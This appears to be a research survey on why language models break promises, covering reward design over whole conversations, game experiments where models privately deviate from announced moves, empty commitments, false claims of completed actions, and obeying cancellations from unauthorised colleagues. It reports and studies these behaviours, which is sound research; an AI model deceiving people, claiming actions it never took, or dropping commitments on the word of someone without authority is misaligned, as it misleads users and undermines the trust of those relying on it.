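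A penalty of a little over 3 is enough to stop the conversation-level learner from promising, because its return includes the later penalty for breaking the promise, which is larger than the gain from making it. Discounting weakens this effect by shrinking later costs. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, a cost of 10 eighteen turns away counts for only 1.5 in turn 2, so promising still gives the higher return even with a penalty of 12. The factor has to be above about 0.935 for declining to give the higher return.

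Many promises don't have this problem. If doing the job carried a penalty of 2 instead of 10, agreeing and then doing it would earn a total reward of 1, and both learners would agree. Turn-level reward encourages the wrong reply when the reply scores well now but leads to a larger loss in later turns. It can also discourage a reply that scores poorly now but leads to more reward later, such as asking what the user wants. Researchers have studied this second error directly.

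### Scoring whole conversations

Lang and colleagues argue that a rater cannot tell whether a chatbot should answer at once or ask for more details without seeing the rest of the conversation. They therefore had the judge compare two complete conversations. Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), looks for a policy whose conversations the judge likes at least as well as those of any rival policy. To value a reply mid-conversation, it estimates how likely the judge is to prefer the finished conversation to one that the comparison policy conducts from the start. This addresses the gap in ordinary ratings because a conversation with a rash promise in turn 2 is now compared with conversations in which the assistant never made that promise.

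In the main experiment, one language model played a teacher and another played a student who might prefer discussions, lectures or hands-on activities. One baseline learned from comparisons of two replies in the same turn, made by a language model that was told to consider their effect on the whole conversation. Another baseline continued the conversation from each reply to its end before a language model compared the two.

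The table shows how strongly one of them, Gemini Ultra, preferred conversations by teachers trained on whole conversations over those by teachers trained with the first baseline. A value of 50% means no preference.

| Training on whole conversations | Smaller model (770 million parameters) | Larger model (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with a learned reward | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO with a mixture policy | 72% | at least 93% |

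Lang and colleagues suggest that the effect of one reply on a whole conversation is hard to judge, and that an estimate of it goes out of date as training changes the model. Both problems apply to promises, because the value of a promise in turn 2 depends on how likely the model is to keep it in turn 20, and training changes that likelihood.

Their second experiment shows a limit of conversation-level reward. A model played a car dealer, and its reward was the car's sale price. Training on comparisons between conversations worked nearly as well as training on the prices themselves, with an average reward of 57.1 compared with 58.4. But the conversation ends with the sale, so a dealer that promised free servicing to get a higher price would collect the reward long before the first service was due.

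Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, keep a score for each reply but base it on what the reply leads to. If $h_j$ is the conversation up to the user's message in turn $j$, $m_j$ the model's reply, $f$ the turns that follow and $g$ the user's goal, the reward is

$$\text{MR}(m_j \mid h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\bigl[R^*(h_j, m_j, f \mid g)\bigr].$$

To estimate this average, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times. $R^*$ is the sum of task success and a judge's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for length.

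The researchers trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B this way. In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words but doesn't give the details. A reward for immediate helpfulness favoured a reply that guessed the details wrongly, while the forward-looking reward favoured one that asked about them. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification 53% of the time, compared with 16% for the original model. It also asked unnecessary questions more often, so its accuracy on clear questions fell from 90% to 72%.

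Wu and colleagues also compared rewards for the immediate reply with rewards that looked one, two or three turns ahead, on a document-writing task. Looking ahead gave better documents, shorter conversations and more interaction, and they recommend two turns as a compromise between benefit and computation. Two turns are enough to measure the value of a question, because the user normally answers it at once. A promise that falls due 18 turns later is outside that window, so agreeing to it would still score +3.

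A longer window might not be enough either. The simulated user has its own goal and may never mention a promise the assistant forgot. The length penalty also lowers the reward when the assistant checks every figure without being asked, and the check helps only if it changes the final document or the judge rewards it.

In a study with 201 people, an assistant trained with a reward for looking ahead raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%. Between turns 6 and 9, ratings of the original model fell, while ratings of the trained one rose. Yet one participant complained that the trained assistant asked for information they had already given, so this kind of reward doesn't guarantee that a model will make good use of earlier turns.

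Both groups thus trained the same underlying model with short-sighted and far-sighted rewards. This is the comparison needed to test whether the form of the reward affects promise-keeping, but neither group measured whether the models kept their promises. Their results show that far-sighted rewards can improve conversations by the judges' standards, but not whether they would also make a model more reliable. The models were also much smaller than today's leading assistants, and the experiments don't show what rewards Anthropic or OpenAI use.

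### Dividing the credit among turns

When a whole conversation receives a single score, the learner has to determine which replies contributed to it. This is the credit assignment problem, and much recent work on it gives each turn its own number. Unlike a turn-level reward, this number represents the turn's share in the final outcome.

In the example of the tedious job, suppose the assistant agrees half the time and always does what it agreed to. The average return is −3.5, so the return from agreeing is 3.5 below average and the return from declining is 3.5 above it. With a turn-level reward, the average is 1.5 and the reward for agreeing is 1.5 above it. Good credit assignment would therefore discourage agreeing, while turn-level reward would encourage it.

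An early approach, which *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) surveys, extends methods for learning from pairs of replies to pairs of whole dialogues or sequences of actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes several that work turn by turn:

- SWEET-RL trains a critic, a model that estimates how well things are going, with access to information the agent doesn't have.
- Turn-PPO treats a complete reply and the response to it as one large action.
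- TARL has a language model judge every turn, and it improved the success rate of tool-using agents on a benchmark called τ-bench.
- ITPO infers each turn's credit without a separately trained critic. In tutoring and recommendation tasks, it was competitive with methods that train one, at a fraction of the computing cost.

A developer could adapt some of these methods to promises. SWEET-RL's critic could receive a list of the commitments still open, and TARL's judge could check each reply against that list.

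*VETTA* (2026) estimates credit for whole replies and for the individual tokens within them, and finds that combining the two improves agents' performance. Token-level credit would be useful when a reply contains both a good draft and a rash promise such as "I'll have the rest checked by tonight", since only the promise should be penalized.

Other methods could weaken the incentive to keep promises. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) pools evidence from steps in different attempts, giving more weight to steps that are closer in meaning. This consistently improved models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But two conversations may be almost identical at turn 20 except that the assistant made a promise in only one. If the similarity measure gave little weight to the promise, the method would average the two conversations together, and the credit for keeping the promise would partly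 cancel out.

These methods can only distribute credit for what the score measures. If the reward depends only on the final answer, even perfect credit assignment measures only how much each turn contributed to that answer, and the model receives no penalty for a broken promise that did not affect it.

### What the developers' rules say

Developers also write documents that describe how their models should behave, and these can guide training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document from January 2026, Askell and Carlsmith write that the document plays a crucial role in training but that Claude may not always live up to it.

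Its standard of honesty applies when Claude makes a promise. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and should basically never deceive anyone it deals with. An assistant that says it will check the figures, while knowing that it can't or won't, violates that standard. An assistant that meant it and later drops the check did not lie in turn 2, so this standard doesn't explain why it should still do the check. The passages on helpfulness give part of the reason. Under them, Claude should consider a user's final goals as well as the immediate request, and be open about any part of a task it is not doing. An assistant that sends only the title in turn 20 should therefore at least mention that it has not checked the figures.

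Askell and Carlsmith also give a reason for honesty that resembles the argument from reputation. Because Claude talks to so many people, it is in "an unusually repeated game", where a deception that seems harmless in one conversation can damage trust in all the others. They also warn against technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. A turn-level reward for pleasant replies would produce technology much like this.

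When Claude's priorities conflict, the document calls for an overall judgement in which higher priorities generally dominate but lower ones do more than break ties. A promise that fell under honesty would therefore usually outweigh convenience. The document reserves firm rules for a few situations, including those where a lack of firm commitments would give others a reason to manipulate the model. An assistant that gives up its promises whenever someone pushes hard enough creates that incentive.

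OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails where its abilities matter most. The passage also warns against the opposite fault, a model deciding for itself what the user "really" wants. In turn 20, the model would commit the first fault if it left out the check because the user seems happy with the title, and the second if it decided that the user no longer cares about the check.

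Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of the five values, care, includes doing work people can rely on. It also describes a new subsection on how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. This would lead a model to look back at turn 2 for evidence of the user's wishes. Unlike a commitment, that evidence can lose weight as the conversation continues.

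OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an earlier update in August added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". A rule in that section could prevent many empty commitments.

KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI as conceding that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Reward could close part of that gap if the scorer checked replies against the written rules with the whole transcript in view. Anthropic's repeated-game argument is harder to turn into a reward. A broken promise can make a user trust the assistant less next month, or make the user's colleagues trust it less, but a return calculated over one conversation does not count that loss.

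## Promises that language models break for gain

If an agent's reward doesn't account for lost trust, the agent has no incentive to keep a promise once breaking it brings a higher reward. Games are a convenient way to test whether language models behave like this, because the rules fix what every move is worth to every player.

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) tested nine models on six standard games, in groups of three to five players. The prompt gave one model the rules, the move it had "publicly announced" and the moves the other players had announced. The model then chose its actual move in private.

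| Game | Choice | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteer's Dilemma | volunteer or not | One volunteer saves everyone, but volunteers miss out on a gain of 1 |
| Diner's Dilemma | cheap or expensive dish | The diners split the bill equally |
| El Farol Bar | go or stay at home | The bar is pleasant only if fewer than half of the players go |
| Tragedy of the Commons | catch 0 to 5 fish | The lake collapses if the total exceeds three fish per player |
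| Public Goods | contribute 0 to 5 tokens | The pool grows by half, but everyone shares it equally |
| Weakest Link | effort from 0 to 5 | The reward depends on the lowest effort in the group |

The researchers tested each model on every combination of announcements that affects the payoffs, a total of 756 scenarios. They ran each scenario five times and used the model's most frequent move. On average, that move differed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The number of players made little difference.

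### Sorting deviations by who gains

Shi and colleagues compare each deviation with what would have happened if every player had done what they announced. A deviation is "win-win" if the model gains and the group is no worse off, and "selfish" if the model gains and the group loses. It is "altruistic" if the group gains but the model does not, and "sabotaging" if neither gains.

In one fishing scenario with three players, the lake survives a total catch of up to 9. The model has announced a catch of 2, and the other two players have announced 4 each.

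| Model's catch | Total | Lake | Model gets | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | survives | 0 | altruistic |
| 1 | 9 | survives | 1 | win-win |
| 2 | 10 | collapses | 0 | as announced |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 11 to 13 | collapses | 0 | no change |

If the model does what it announced, it destroys the lake. The other two players would surely be glad to release it from its promise, but the game doesn't let them, so catching 1 fish instead counts as a lie.

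The label "win-win" also depends on everyone else sticking to their announcements. Suppose all three players announce a catch of 2. Any one of them could catch 5 instead and bring the total to exactly 9, which is a win-win deviation. If all three catch 5, the total is 15 and nobody gets anything.

On average, the models took an available win-win deviation 72.9% of the time, a selfish one 38.4% of the time, an altruistic one 27.7% and a sabotaging one 19.3%. Models varied widely in how often they took selfish deviations. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini took every profitable deviation in Public Goods and the Diner's Dilemma, where all such deviations harm the group, while Qwen3-30B never deviated in Public Goods.

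### What the models wrote about deviating

Another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning that accompanied 20,428 individual deviations and scored each on a five-level scale.

| Score | What the reasoning contains | Share of deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No mention of the announcement | 49.6% |
| 2 | The announcement as a fact, with no sign that the move departs from it | 4.3% |
| 3 | A neutral acknowledgement, such as "reconsidering" | 29.8% |
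| 4 | Words such as "lie" or "break promise" | 4.7% |
| 5 | Strategy, such as the fact that nobody can see the choice | 11.5% |

The models differed widely, both in how often they deviated and in how often they failed to acknowledge it (scores 1 and 2).

| Model | Deviated | Share of deviations not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 47% |
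| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 21% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 70% |

Shi and colleagues overstate the case for most of these models when they conclude that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of payoffs rather than deliberate deception. Unacknowledged deviations are the majority for only four of the nine models, and their overall share falls from 54% to 42% without GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano. The prompt also asked for only "brief reasoning", and OpenAI filters the reasoning its models show, so a model may have considered the announcement without mentioning it.

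The deviation rates give some independent evidence. The researchers spread the model's own announcements evenly over the available moves, so an agent that never read its announcement would deviate in half of the scenarios with two choices and five sixths of those with six, or 66.7% on average. GPT-5-mini deviated at exactly this rate, so its announcements seem to have had no influence on its moves. A model that ignores its promise entirely is more like one that has forgotten it than one that weighs it and then breaks it.

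### Whether these were promises

The researchers assigned the announcements instead of letting the models make them, so that every model would face the same temptations. One agent normally can't commit another, so strictly speaking the models had made no commitment, though they couldn't have known this from the prompt. In one reply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained that it had announced a catch of 0 to encourage the others to catch more, inventing a motive for a choice the researchers had made.

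Shi and colleagues expect that models that abandon announcements assigned to them would probably abandon their own too. In his master's thesis, *The Structure of Deception* (2026), Shi is more cautious and accepts that an agent might treat its own promises differently. A model that chooses its own announcements might also avoid ones it would have reason to regret, such as a catch that would destroy the lake.

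The rules don't make the announcements binding either. Economists call such messages cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines as costless, non-binding communication with no direct effect on payoffs. Cheap talk can still be informative if the players' interests are sufficiently aligned or if they have reputations to protect, but in a game played once they have none. The prompt also tells the model to maximise its payout, so a model that deviates for gain is following its instructions.

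Most of these announcements are therefore closer to statements of intention than to promises. On Owens's account, someone who abandons a stated intention owes the others a warning, but these games allow no further messages. "Promise-breaking" fits best where other players would lose by relying on the announcement. For example, in a group of five, a diner who announces the cheap dish and orders the expensive one gains 3.80 and costs each of the others 1.20. "Promise-breaking" is the wrong term for a fisher who saves the lake by catching 1 fish instead of the announced 2.

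### Insincere promises and changes of mind

A speaker who says "I'll volunteer" and doesn't may have lied or may have changed their mind. The April experiment can't distinguish the two because it begins after the announcement. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) had models write their own announcements, and recorded each model's private plan, public announcement and action in every round. Groups of five played the same six games for ten rounds. After each round, the players saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted one another.

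The next table averages the results over groups made up entirely of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick.

| Announcement matched the plan | Action matched the announcement | Share |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 47% |
| no | yes | 4% |
| yes | no | 10% |
| no | no | 39% |

The models deviated from their announcements about half of the time, and in about 79% of those cases the model had already planned to do something other than what it announced. The third row contains the changes of mind. The second row contains insincere announcements that the model carried out anyway, which Claude did in 22% of cases in the El Farol Bar.

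GPT-5.2 shows both patterns. In the Diner's Dilemma it deviated 97% of the time, and it had planned almost all of those deviations. In the Volunteer's Dilemma it deviated 29% of the time, but only 4.5% of those deviations were planned. Shi suggests that it planned to volunteer, then dropped the plan as unnecessary after seeing that others had announced the same. When several players do this, nobody volunteers and everyone loses 5. GPT-5.2 averaged −0.73 per round, although volunteering would have guaranteed it 0.

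Insincere promises and later changes of mind call for different remedies. An insincere promise is already wrong when the agent makes it, so a monitor that can read the agent's plan could catch it before anyone relies on it. If the agent makes a sincere promise and later changes its mind, the monitor has nothing to detect until that change happens.

However, the 79% depends partly on the procedure. The planning prompt asks separately what the model will do and what it will say, which suggests to the model that the two might differ. The researchers then show the model its plan again before it announces and before it acts, so a model that simply stays consistent with its earlier text will appear to have premeditated its deception. Shi also ran a simulation in which agents gathered resources and could write any messages they liked. Premeditation was below 5% there, compared with more than 96%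 in some of the games with compulsory announcements. But competing agents in the simulation still planned to withhold information that others would have wanted.

Honesty often improved over the ten rounds, but cooperation did not always improve with it. In Public Goods, GPT-5.2 and Claude both misstated their contributions at least 97% of the time at first, but only 5% and 8% of the time, respectively, by the last round. Claude's payoffs rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so its agents had begun to contribute. GPT-5.2's payoffs ended at 5.03, almost exactly what players get when nobody contributes, so its agents were contributing almost nothing and usually announcing this truthfully.

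### When models disagree about what an announcement means

Llama had the highest deviation rate in the Diner's Dilemma, at 98%, but it did not deviate for gain. Its agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned 2.99 each, while GPT-5.2's agents all ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00 each.

Llama did badly in groups with other models. A single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which earned 2.37 each, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. It did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. When the others announced the cheap dish, Llama ordered it but they did not. Shi and colleagues infer that Llama treats announcements as commitments that help the group coordinate, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk.

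Llama's choices don't fully fit this explanation. If the other four players always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs imply that Llama ordered the cheap one in about 31% of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52% with Claude. When it played with other Llamas, it ordered the cheap dish in nearly every round, although they had all announced the expensive one. An agent that believed those announcements would have expected the others to order the expensive dish. Llama clearly responds to which models it plays with, but its choices don't show that it consistently treats announcements as binding.

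A single Claude agent among GPT-5.2 agents, or a single GPT-5.2 agent among Claude agents, had no such trouble. In the first round, both models usually announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth, they still ordered the expensive dish but announced it truthfully. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 out of 5, although their payoffs stayed at 2.00 throughout.

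Players keep their promises much more often in some repeated games. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) covers repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in which people played against an AI or one another. Players kept 94–98% of their promises to cooperate but carried out only half of their threats to punish. People took part in all of these games, so these rates are not for language models alone.

### Agreements in Diplomacy

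Researchers have studied artificial agents' agreements in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate and then move simultaneously. The rules don't bind players to their agreements. In 2022, János Kramár and colleagues gave game-playing agents a formal way to agree on joint moves. Agents that broke their agreements gained an advantage over honest ones, but the honest agents greatly reduced that advantage by punishing them. In the same year, Meta's CICERO reached human-level play by combining a language model with a planning algorithm. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis found CICERO's success came mainly from strategy rather than communication.

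*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that many studies of language models as negotiators focus on how the game ends, so evidence about individual promises is scarce. Duffy and colleagues tracked such promises by having four general-purpose models play France in eight games of Diplomacy each. One copy of GPT-4o identified France's promises, and another checked them against France's next set of orders. The share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2.

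How often the models broke their promises depended more on the kind of promise than on the model. The four models broke 66–76% of their promises to support another player's unit and 60–78% of those to join an attack, but only 10–30% of those to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues suggest that models keep promises that are easy to keep and break those that would limit their freedom.

But a model that ignored its promises would produce much the same pattern, because almost any set of orders keeps a promise of neutrality, while a promise of support usually requires one particular order. Duffy and colleagues also report that models rarely used support orders and often got them wrong, and that extra instructions and examples hardly helped. A model that tries to support an ally but writes an invalid order has failed to keep its promise by mistake rather than for gain.

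Negotiation may sometimes restrain a player. OpenAI's o3 scored only slightly higher than Kimi-K2 when players could negotiate, but clearly higher when they couldn't. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other powers made it reluctant to take their territory.

### Maximising payoffs or misreading the rules

A model that has learned to maximise payoffs should break a promise when it gains by doing so and keep it otherwise. GPT-5 did this in the El Farol Bar game in Shi and colleagues' April experiment, breaking its promise in half of the scenarios and gaining every time.

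Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the opposite of what it had announced in every scenario with three or four players, and this lowered its payoff in half of them. When it had announced that it would go and everyone else had announced that they would stay at home, it stayed at home too and gave up 10 in payoff. Maximising payoffs doesn't explain this. Claude may have taken the prompt's request for its "actual action" as a hint that the action should differ from the announcement.

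Other replies contain plain mistakes. Several count the other players' announced catches as fish already caught. In one, Qwen3-30B's reasoning concludes that keeping to its announced catch of 0 is best, but its recorded move is 5. Claude made a similar error in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments on apologies, where it confused which option meant cooperation.

Asking a model to work out the payoff of each move before it chooses would expose many such mistakes. Changing the payoffs would test the other explanation. With five diners, a fine of 3 for ordering something other than the announced dish still leaves a gain of 0.80 from switching to the expensive one, but a fine of 5 turns the gain into a loss. A maximiser that understands the rules should switch when the fine is 3 and keep to the announced dish when it is 5. A model that has misread the game has no reason to behave differently between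 the two.

Even a model that passes this test may only be obeying the prompt. To show that it has a habit of its own, researchers would have to remove the instruction to maximise its payout and see whether it still deviates for gain. They could also state in the rules that announcements are binding. If the model then stopped deviating, it had been treating announcements as non-binding, which is a reasonable reading of rules that don't say otherwise. If it kept deviating, "promise-breaking" would be a fair description. To trace the habit to reward, researchers would also have to compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, which neither experiment did.

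## Promises that are forgotten, impossible or wrongly dropped

In the games, models could often gain by breaking their word, but assistants also fail to keep promises when they gain nothing. They promise things they cannot do, fail to act when the time comes, or drop a promise because the wrong person told them to. These failures may look the same to the user, but they have different causes, and a different reward is more likely to fix some than others.

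### Promises the agent cannot keep

Tang and colleagues measured how often models make empty commitments, which are promises that their tools or running conditions make impossible from the start. They also counted two related failures. A *false action claim* reports something as done ("Reminder set") when the agent has done nothing. An *unanchored* promise is one the agent could keep only by calling a tool before its turn ends, but it doesn't make the call. For example, an agent with a scheduler writes "I'll remind you at 9 am" and never creates the reminder.

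Each model received 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning", in five setups. The model had no tools in the first setup and basic ones, such as a clock and a calculator, in the second. The other three added a scheduler, a memory that lasts between conversations, or a way to pass requests to human staff.

With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models (which anyone can download) failed in 45.9% of responses, making an empty commitment in 37.2% and falsely claiming to have acted in 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much more capable OpenAI model, failed in 4.4%. It usually told the user that it couldn't do what they asked.

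GPT-6.1 Sol also labelled all the responses, including its own. Two people checked a sample and judged some of the labelled failures to be honest refusals or clarifying questions. Even if all such cases count as successes, the small models failed at least 31.5% of the time. The failure rate also depends heavily on the request. The models failed in 82% of responses when asked to remember something for next time, but in 26% when given requests from a collection of voice-assistant commands.

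Tang and colleagues tried three fixes. The first added a few facts to the model's standing instructions, for example that it runs only when the user sends a message. The second added orders, such as never to promise a later action without scheduling it. The third ran a checker on each finished reply and had the model rewrite any the checker flagged. The table shows the percentage-point changes for the small models. A needless refusal is one where the agent could have done what the user asked.

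| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Orders | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

A scheduler makes 193 of the 293 requests possible. In one pass through all 293, the orders therefore prevent about 13 failures and cause about 17 needless refusals, while rewriting prevents about 37 failures and causes about 2 needless refusals. Rewriting did more harm for agents with a memory instead of a scheduler, where it raised needless refusals by 5.0 points. It also only stops the agent from saying that there will be a reminder, and never sets the missing one.

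In the setup without tools, giving the models the facts about what they can do was enough to remove nearly half of the failures, so many of these failures come from missing information. The rest remained, which suggests a tendency to agree to requests. Training could easily produce that tendency. A rater who scores "Sure, I'll remind you" right after reading it doesn't see that no reminder comes, and a turn-level reward likewise leaves out the later consequences of a rash promise.

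Here, however, a turn-level reward could penalise an empty promise without a longer return, as long as the scorer knew which tools the agent had. The reward would also have to penalise needless refusals, or the model could avoid penalties by declining every request. Tang and colleagues used their checker to measure failures and flag replies for rewriting, but they did not train a model with it, so their results don't show how well it would work as a training signal.

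### Remembering at the right moment

The assistant in the grant example can keep its promise, but it has to remember to do the check when the final budget arrives. Psychologists call this *prospective memory*, which means remembering to carry out an intention at the right time while busy with something else.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether a model remembers deferred tasks during a simulated week of 80 steps, adapted from a board game that psychologists use with people. At each step, the model picks an everyday activity and decides whether any deferred task is due. The week contains 81 such tasks, along with 74 decoys. Some tasks depend on the time and others on an event, which the model may discover only by checking its email or another source. The scenario also cancels or changes tasks eleven times.

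The score has to penalise both missed tasks and unnecessary actions. If $TP$ is the number of due tasks the model carries out, $FP$ the number of actions it takes that are not due, and $FN$ the number of due tasks it misses, the score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

For example, a model that carries out 60 of the 81 tasks and takes 30 wrong actions scores 120/(120 + 30 + 21), or about 70%.

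Eight models averaged 60.0% without help. The best of the seven aids that Liu and Gabriel tried let the model switch on a regular prompt to check for news. It raised the average to 65.1%, and GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with it. With a mandatory prompt every 30 minutes, the average fell to 57.8%, and the models took 489 wrong actions in total, compared with 178 when they controlled the prompt themselves. No aid got the models to carry out more than half of the tasks announced on an earlier day, or more than half of those that had changed.

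The models have not necessarily lost the information. *TriggerBench* (2026) found that with 100,000 tokens of context, models could answer questions about earlier content almost perfectly, but were much worse at acting on it without being asked. An assistant that would otherwise have skipped the promised check may therefore answer correctly when the user asks "what did you promise me?" in turn 20.

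Better bookkeeping helps a great deal. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, moved task tracking into ordinary program code and left the model only limited language work. With this system, DeepSeek-Chat scored 82.9% on PM-Bench. Gemma-E2B, a small model, scored 4.2% on its own, at most 6.6% with any of seven systems built for recalling the past, and 66.2% with the new system. Zhao and Wu did no further training, so the models' motivation, if they have any, did not change.

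This points to memory as the cause, or more exactly to the link between a stored intention and its cue. A reward given when a promise falls due might strengthen that link, as it did for the agents on the invisible path. It would have to balance the two kinds of mistake, though. Suppose a missed task lowers the reward by $m$ and a wrong action lowers it by $f$. An agent that thinks a task is due with probability $p$ does better to act when

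$$p\,m > (1-p)\,f.$$

With $m$ at 5 and $f$ at 1, the agent acts whenever $p$ is above one sixth. An agent with poor memory would then keep few users waiting but send many unwanted emails.

### Prohibitions that wear off

An agent that promises to keep a draft private has to keep it private in every turn, so even a small failure rate adds up over a long conversation.

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested whether the failure rate also rises as a conversation grows. Models worked through a simulated server fault. In turn 2 they had to read and acknowledge eight rules about their replies, three requiring something and five forbidding something. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report. The study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 12 models and 4,416 trials.

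Mistral Large 3 produced the most striking result. The table shows the share of its reports that followed each of six rules, with 30 trials per figure.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
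| Never use "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions decay while requirements persist is too general. The fall from 73% to 33% concerns one rule in one model, and three of the five prohibitions held up well. Gemma 4 broke a rule in only 2 of its 363 trials. Qwen 3.5 was required to end its reports with an audit marker but did so in fewer than half of the trials at every length. Gamage recorded results for each rule in only four of the 12 models.

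Where the decay occurs, it has two main explanations. One is that, as the conversation grows, the rule in turn 2 competes with more text for the model's attention. The other is that models imitate their own earlier replies. A reply with the incident number gives the next one an example to follow, but a reply without bullet points contains no sign of the rule, and a single lapse provides an example of breaking it. Gamage favours the first explanation but acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate them.

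Habit may matter too. Chat models often use bullet points and code blocks in technical reports, whereas they can easily avoid the word "however". If earlier training rewarded neat formatting, a model has to resist a rewarded habit to follow the rule in turn 2. Training with a scorer that checks late replies against early rules could weaken this habit. Gamage reports that repeating the rules restores compliance, so operators can do that in the meantime. These results don't show how soon a model would break a promise of confidentiality, since Gamage tested only style rules, chosen because safety training doesn't cover them.

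Compliance also declines in more ordinary conversations. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models that had to follow a single rule from the first turn followed it less and less, on average, over 50 turns. When users added or replaced rules at random points, compliance fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last.

### Whose cancellation counts

Tests like these reward a model for holding on to what it was told. *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026) points out that they score only whether the model complies with current requirements. They don't show whether it drops a promise when someone entitled to cancel it does so, or keeps the promise when anyone else tries to cancel it.

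Wei and colleagues tested both in scripted workplace chats. In each episode, a colleague asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room once the agenda is final. The transcript already includes the assistant's promise to do it. Somebody may later try to cancel the request, and after one or twenty further steps a notice appears that the condition holds. There are fifteen versions, which differ in who speaks and what they say. The researchers combined these with two operator policies (one explains who may cancel, the other doesn't mention it), the two lengths, eight kinds of promise and three wordings, making 1,440 episodes. They used a quarter of the episodes for development and report results on the rest.

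An agent can make two opposite errors. In an *override*, it carries out a promise after someone with the authority to cancel it has done so. In an *unauthorised release*, it drops a promise on the word of someone without that authority and doesn't ask the creditor. The next table gives the rates of both errors when the policy didn't specify who may cancel.

| Model | Dropped when nobody cancelled | Override | Unauthorised release |
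|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 53% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 32% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 21% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

The first column is a baseline for forgetting. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when someone with no right to cancel them had, so it was mostly forgetting the promises rather than obeying the cancellation. The baseline slightly overstates forgetting because one kind of promise was to post an announcement whose text was missing, and some models asked for the text instead of posting.

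The overrides also look like memory failures. When Alice cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B accepted the release, replying "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", but it booked the room a few turns later, when the agenda became final.

The larger models rarely did this, but they usually made the mistake of obeying anyone who cancelled directly. When a colleague of equal rank told them to drop Alice's request, Qwen3.8-27B did so in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful with hints. If the colleague said only that the room probably wouldn't be needed, it asked Alice in 92% of runs. After Alice had cancelled, five of the six models revived the promise in at least 67% of runs when a colleague told them to "go ahead after all", while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%.

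Wei and colleagues gave the models information one piece at a time to find out what they were missing. They first added a sentence saying that only the person who received a promise, or someone that person names, can release the agent from it. This reduced unauthorised releases by Qwen3.8-27B from 64% to 37%, but hardly affected overrides by the smaller models. Next they added a note to every turn that listed the open promise and the person owed it. Unauthorised releases by Qwen3.8-27B fell to 10%, but overrides by Gemma rose from 53% to 74%, because the note still listed the promise as open after Alice had cancelled it. Gemma's overrides fell, to 32%, only when the note also recorded the release.

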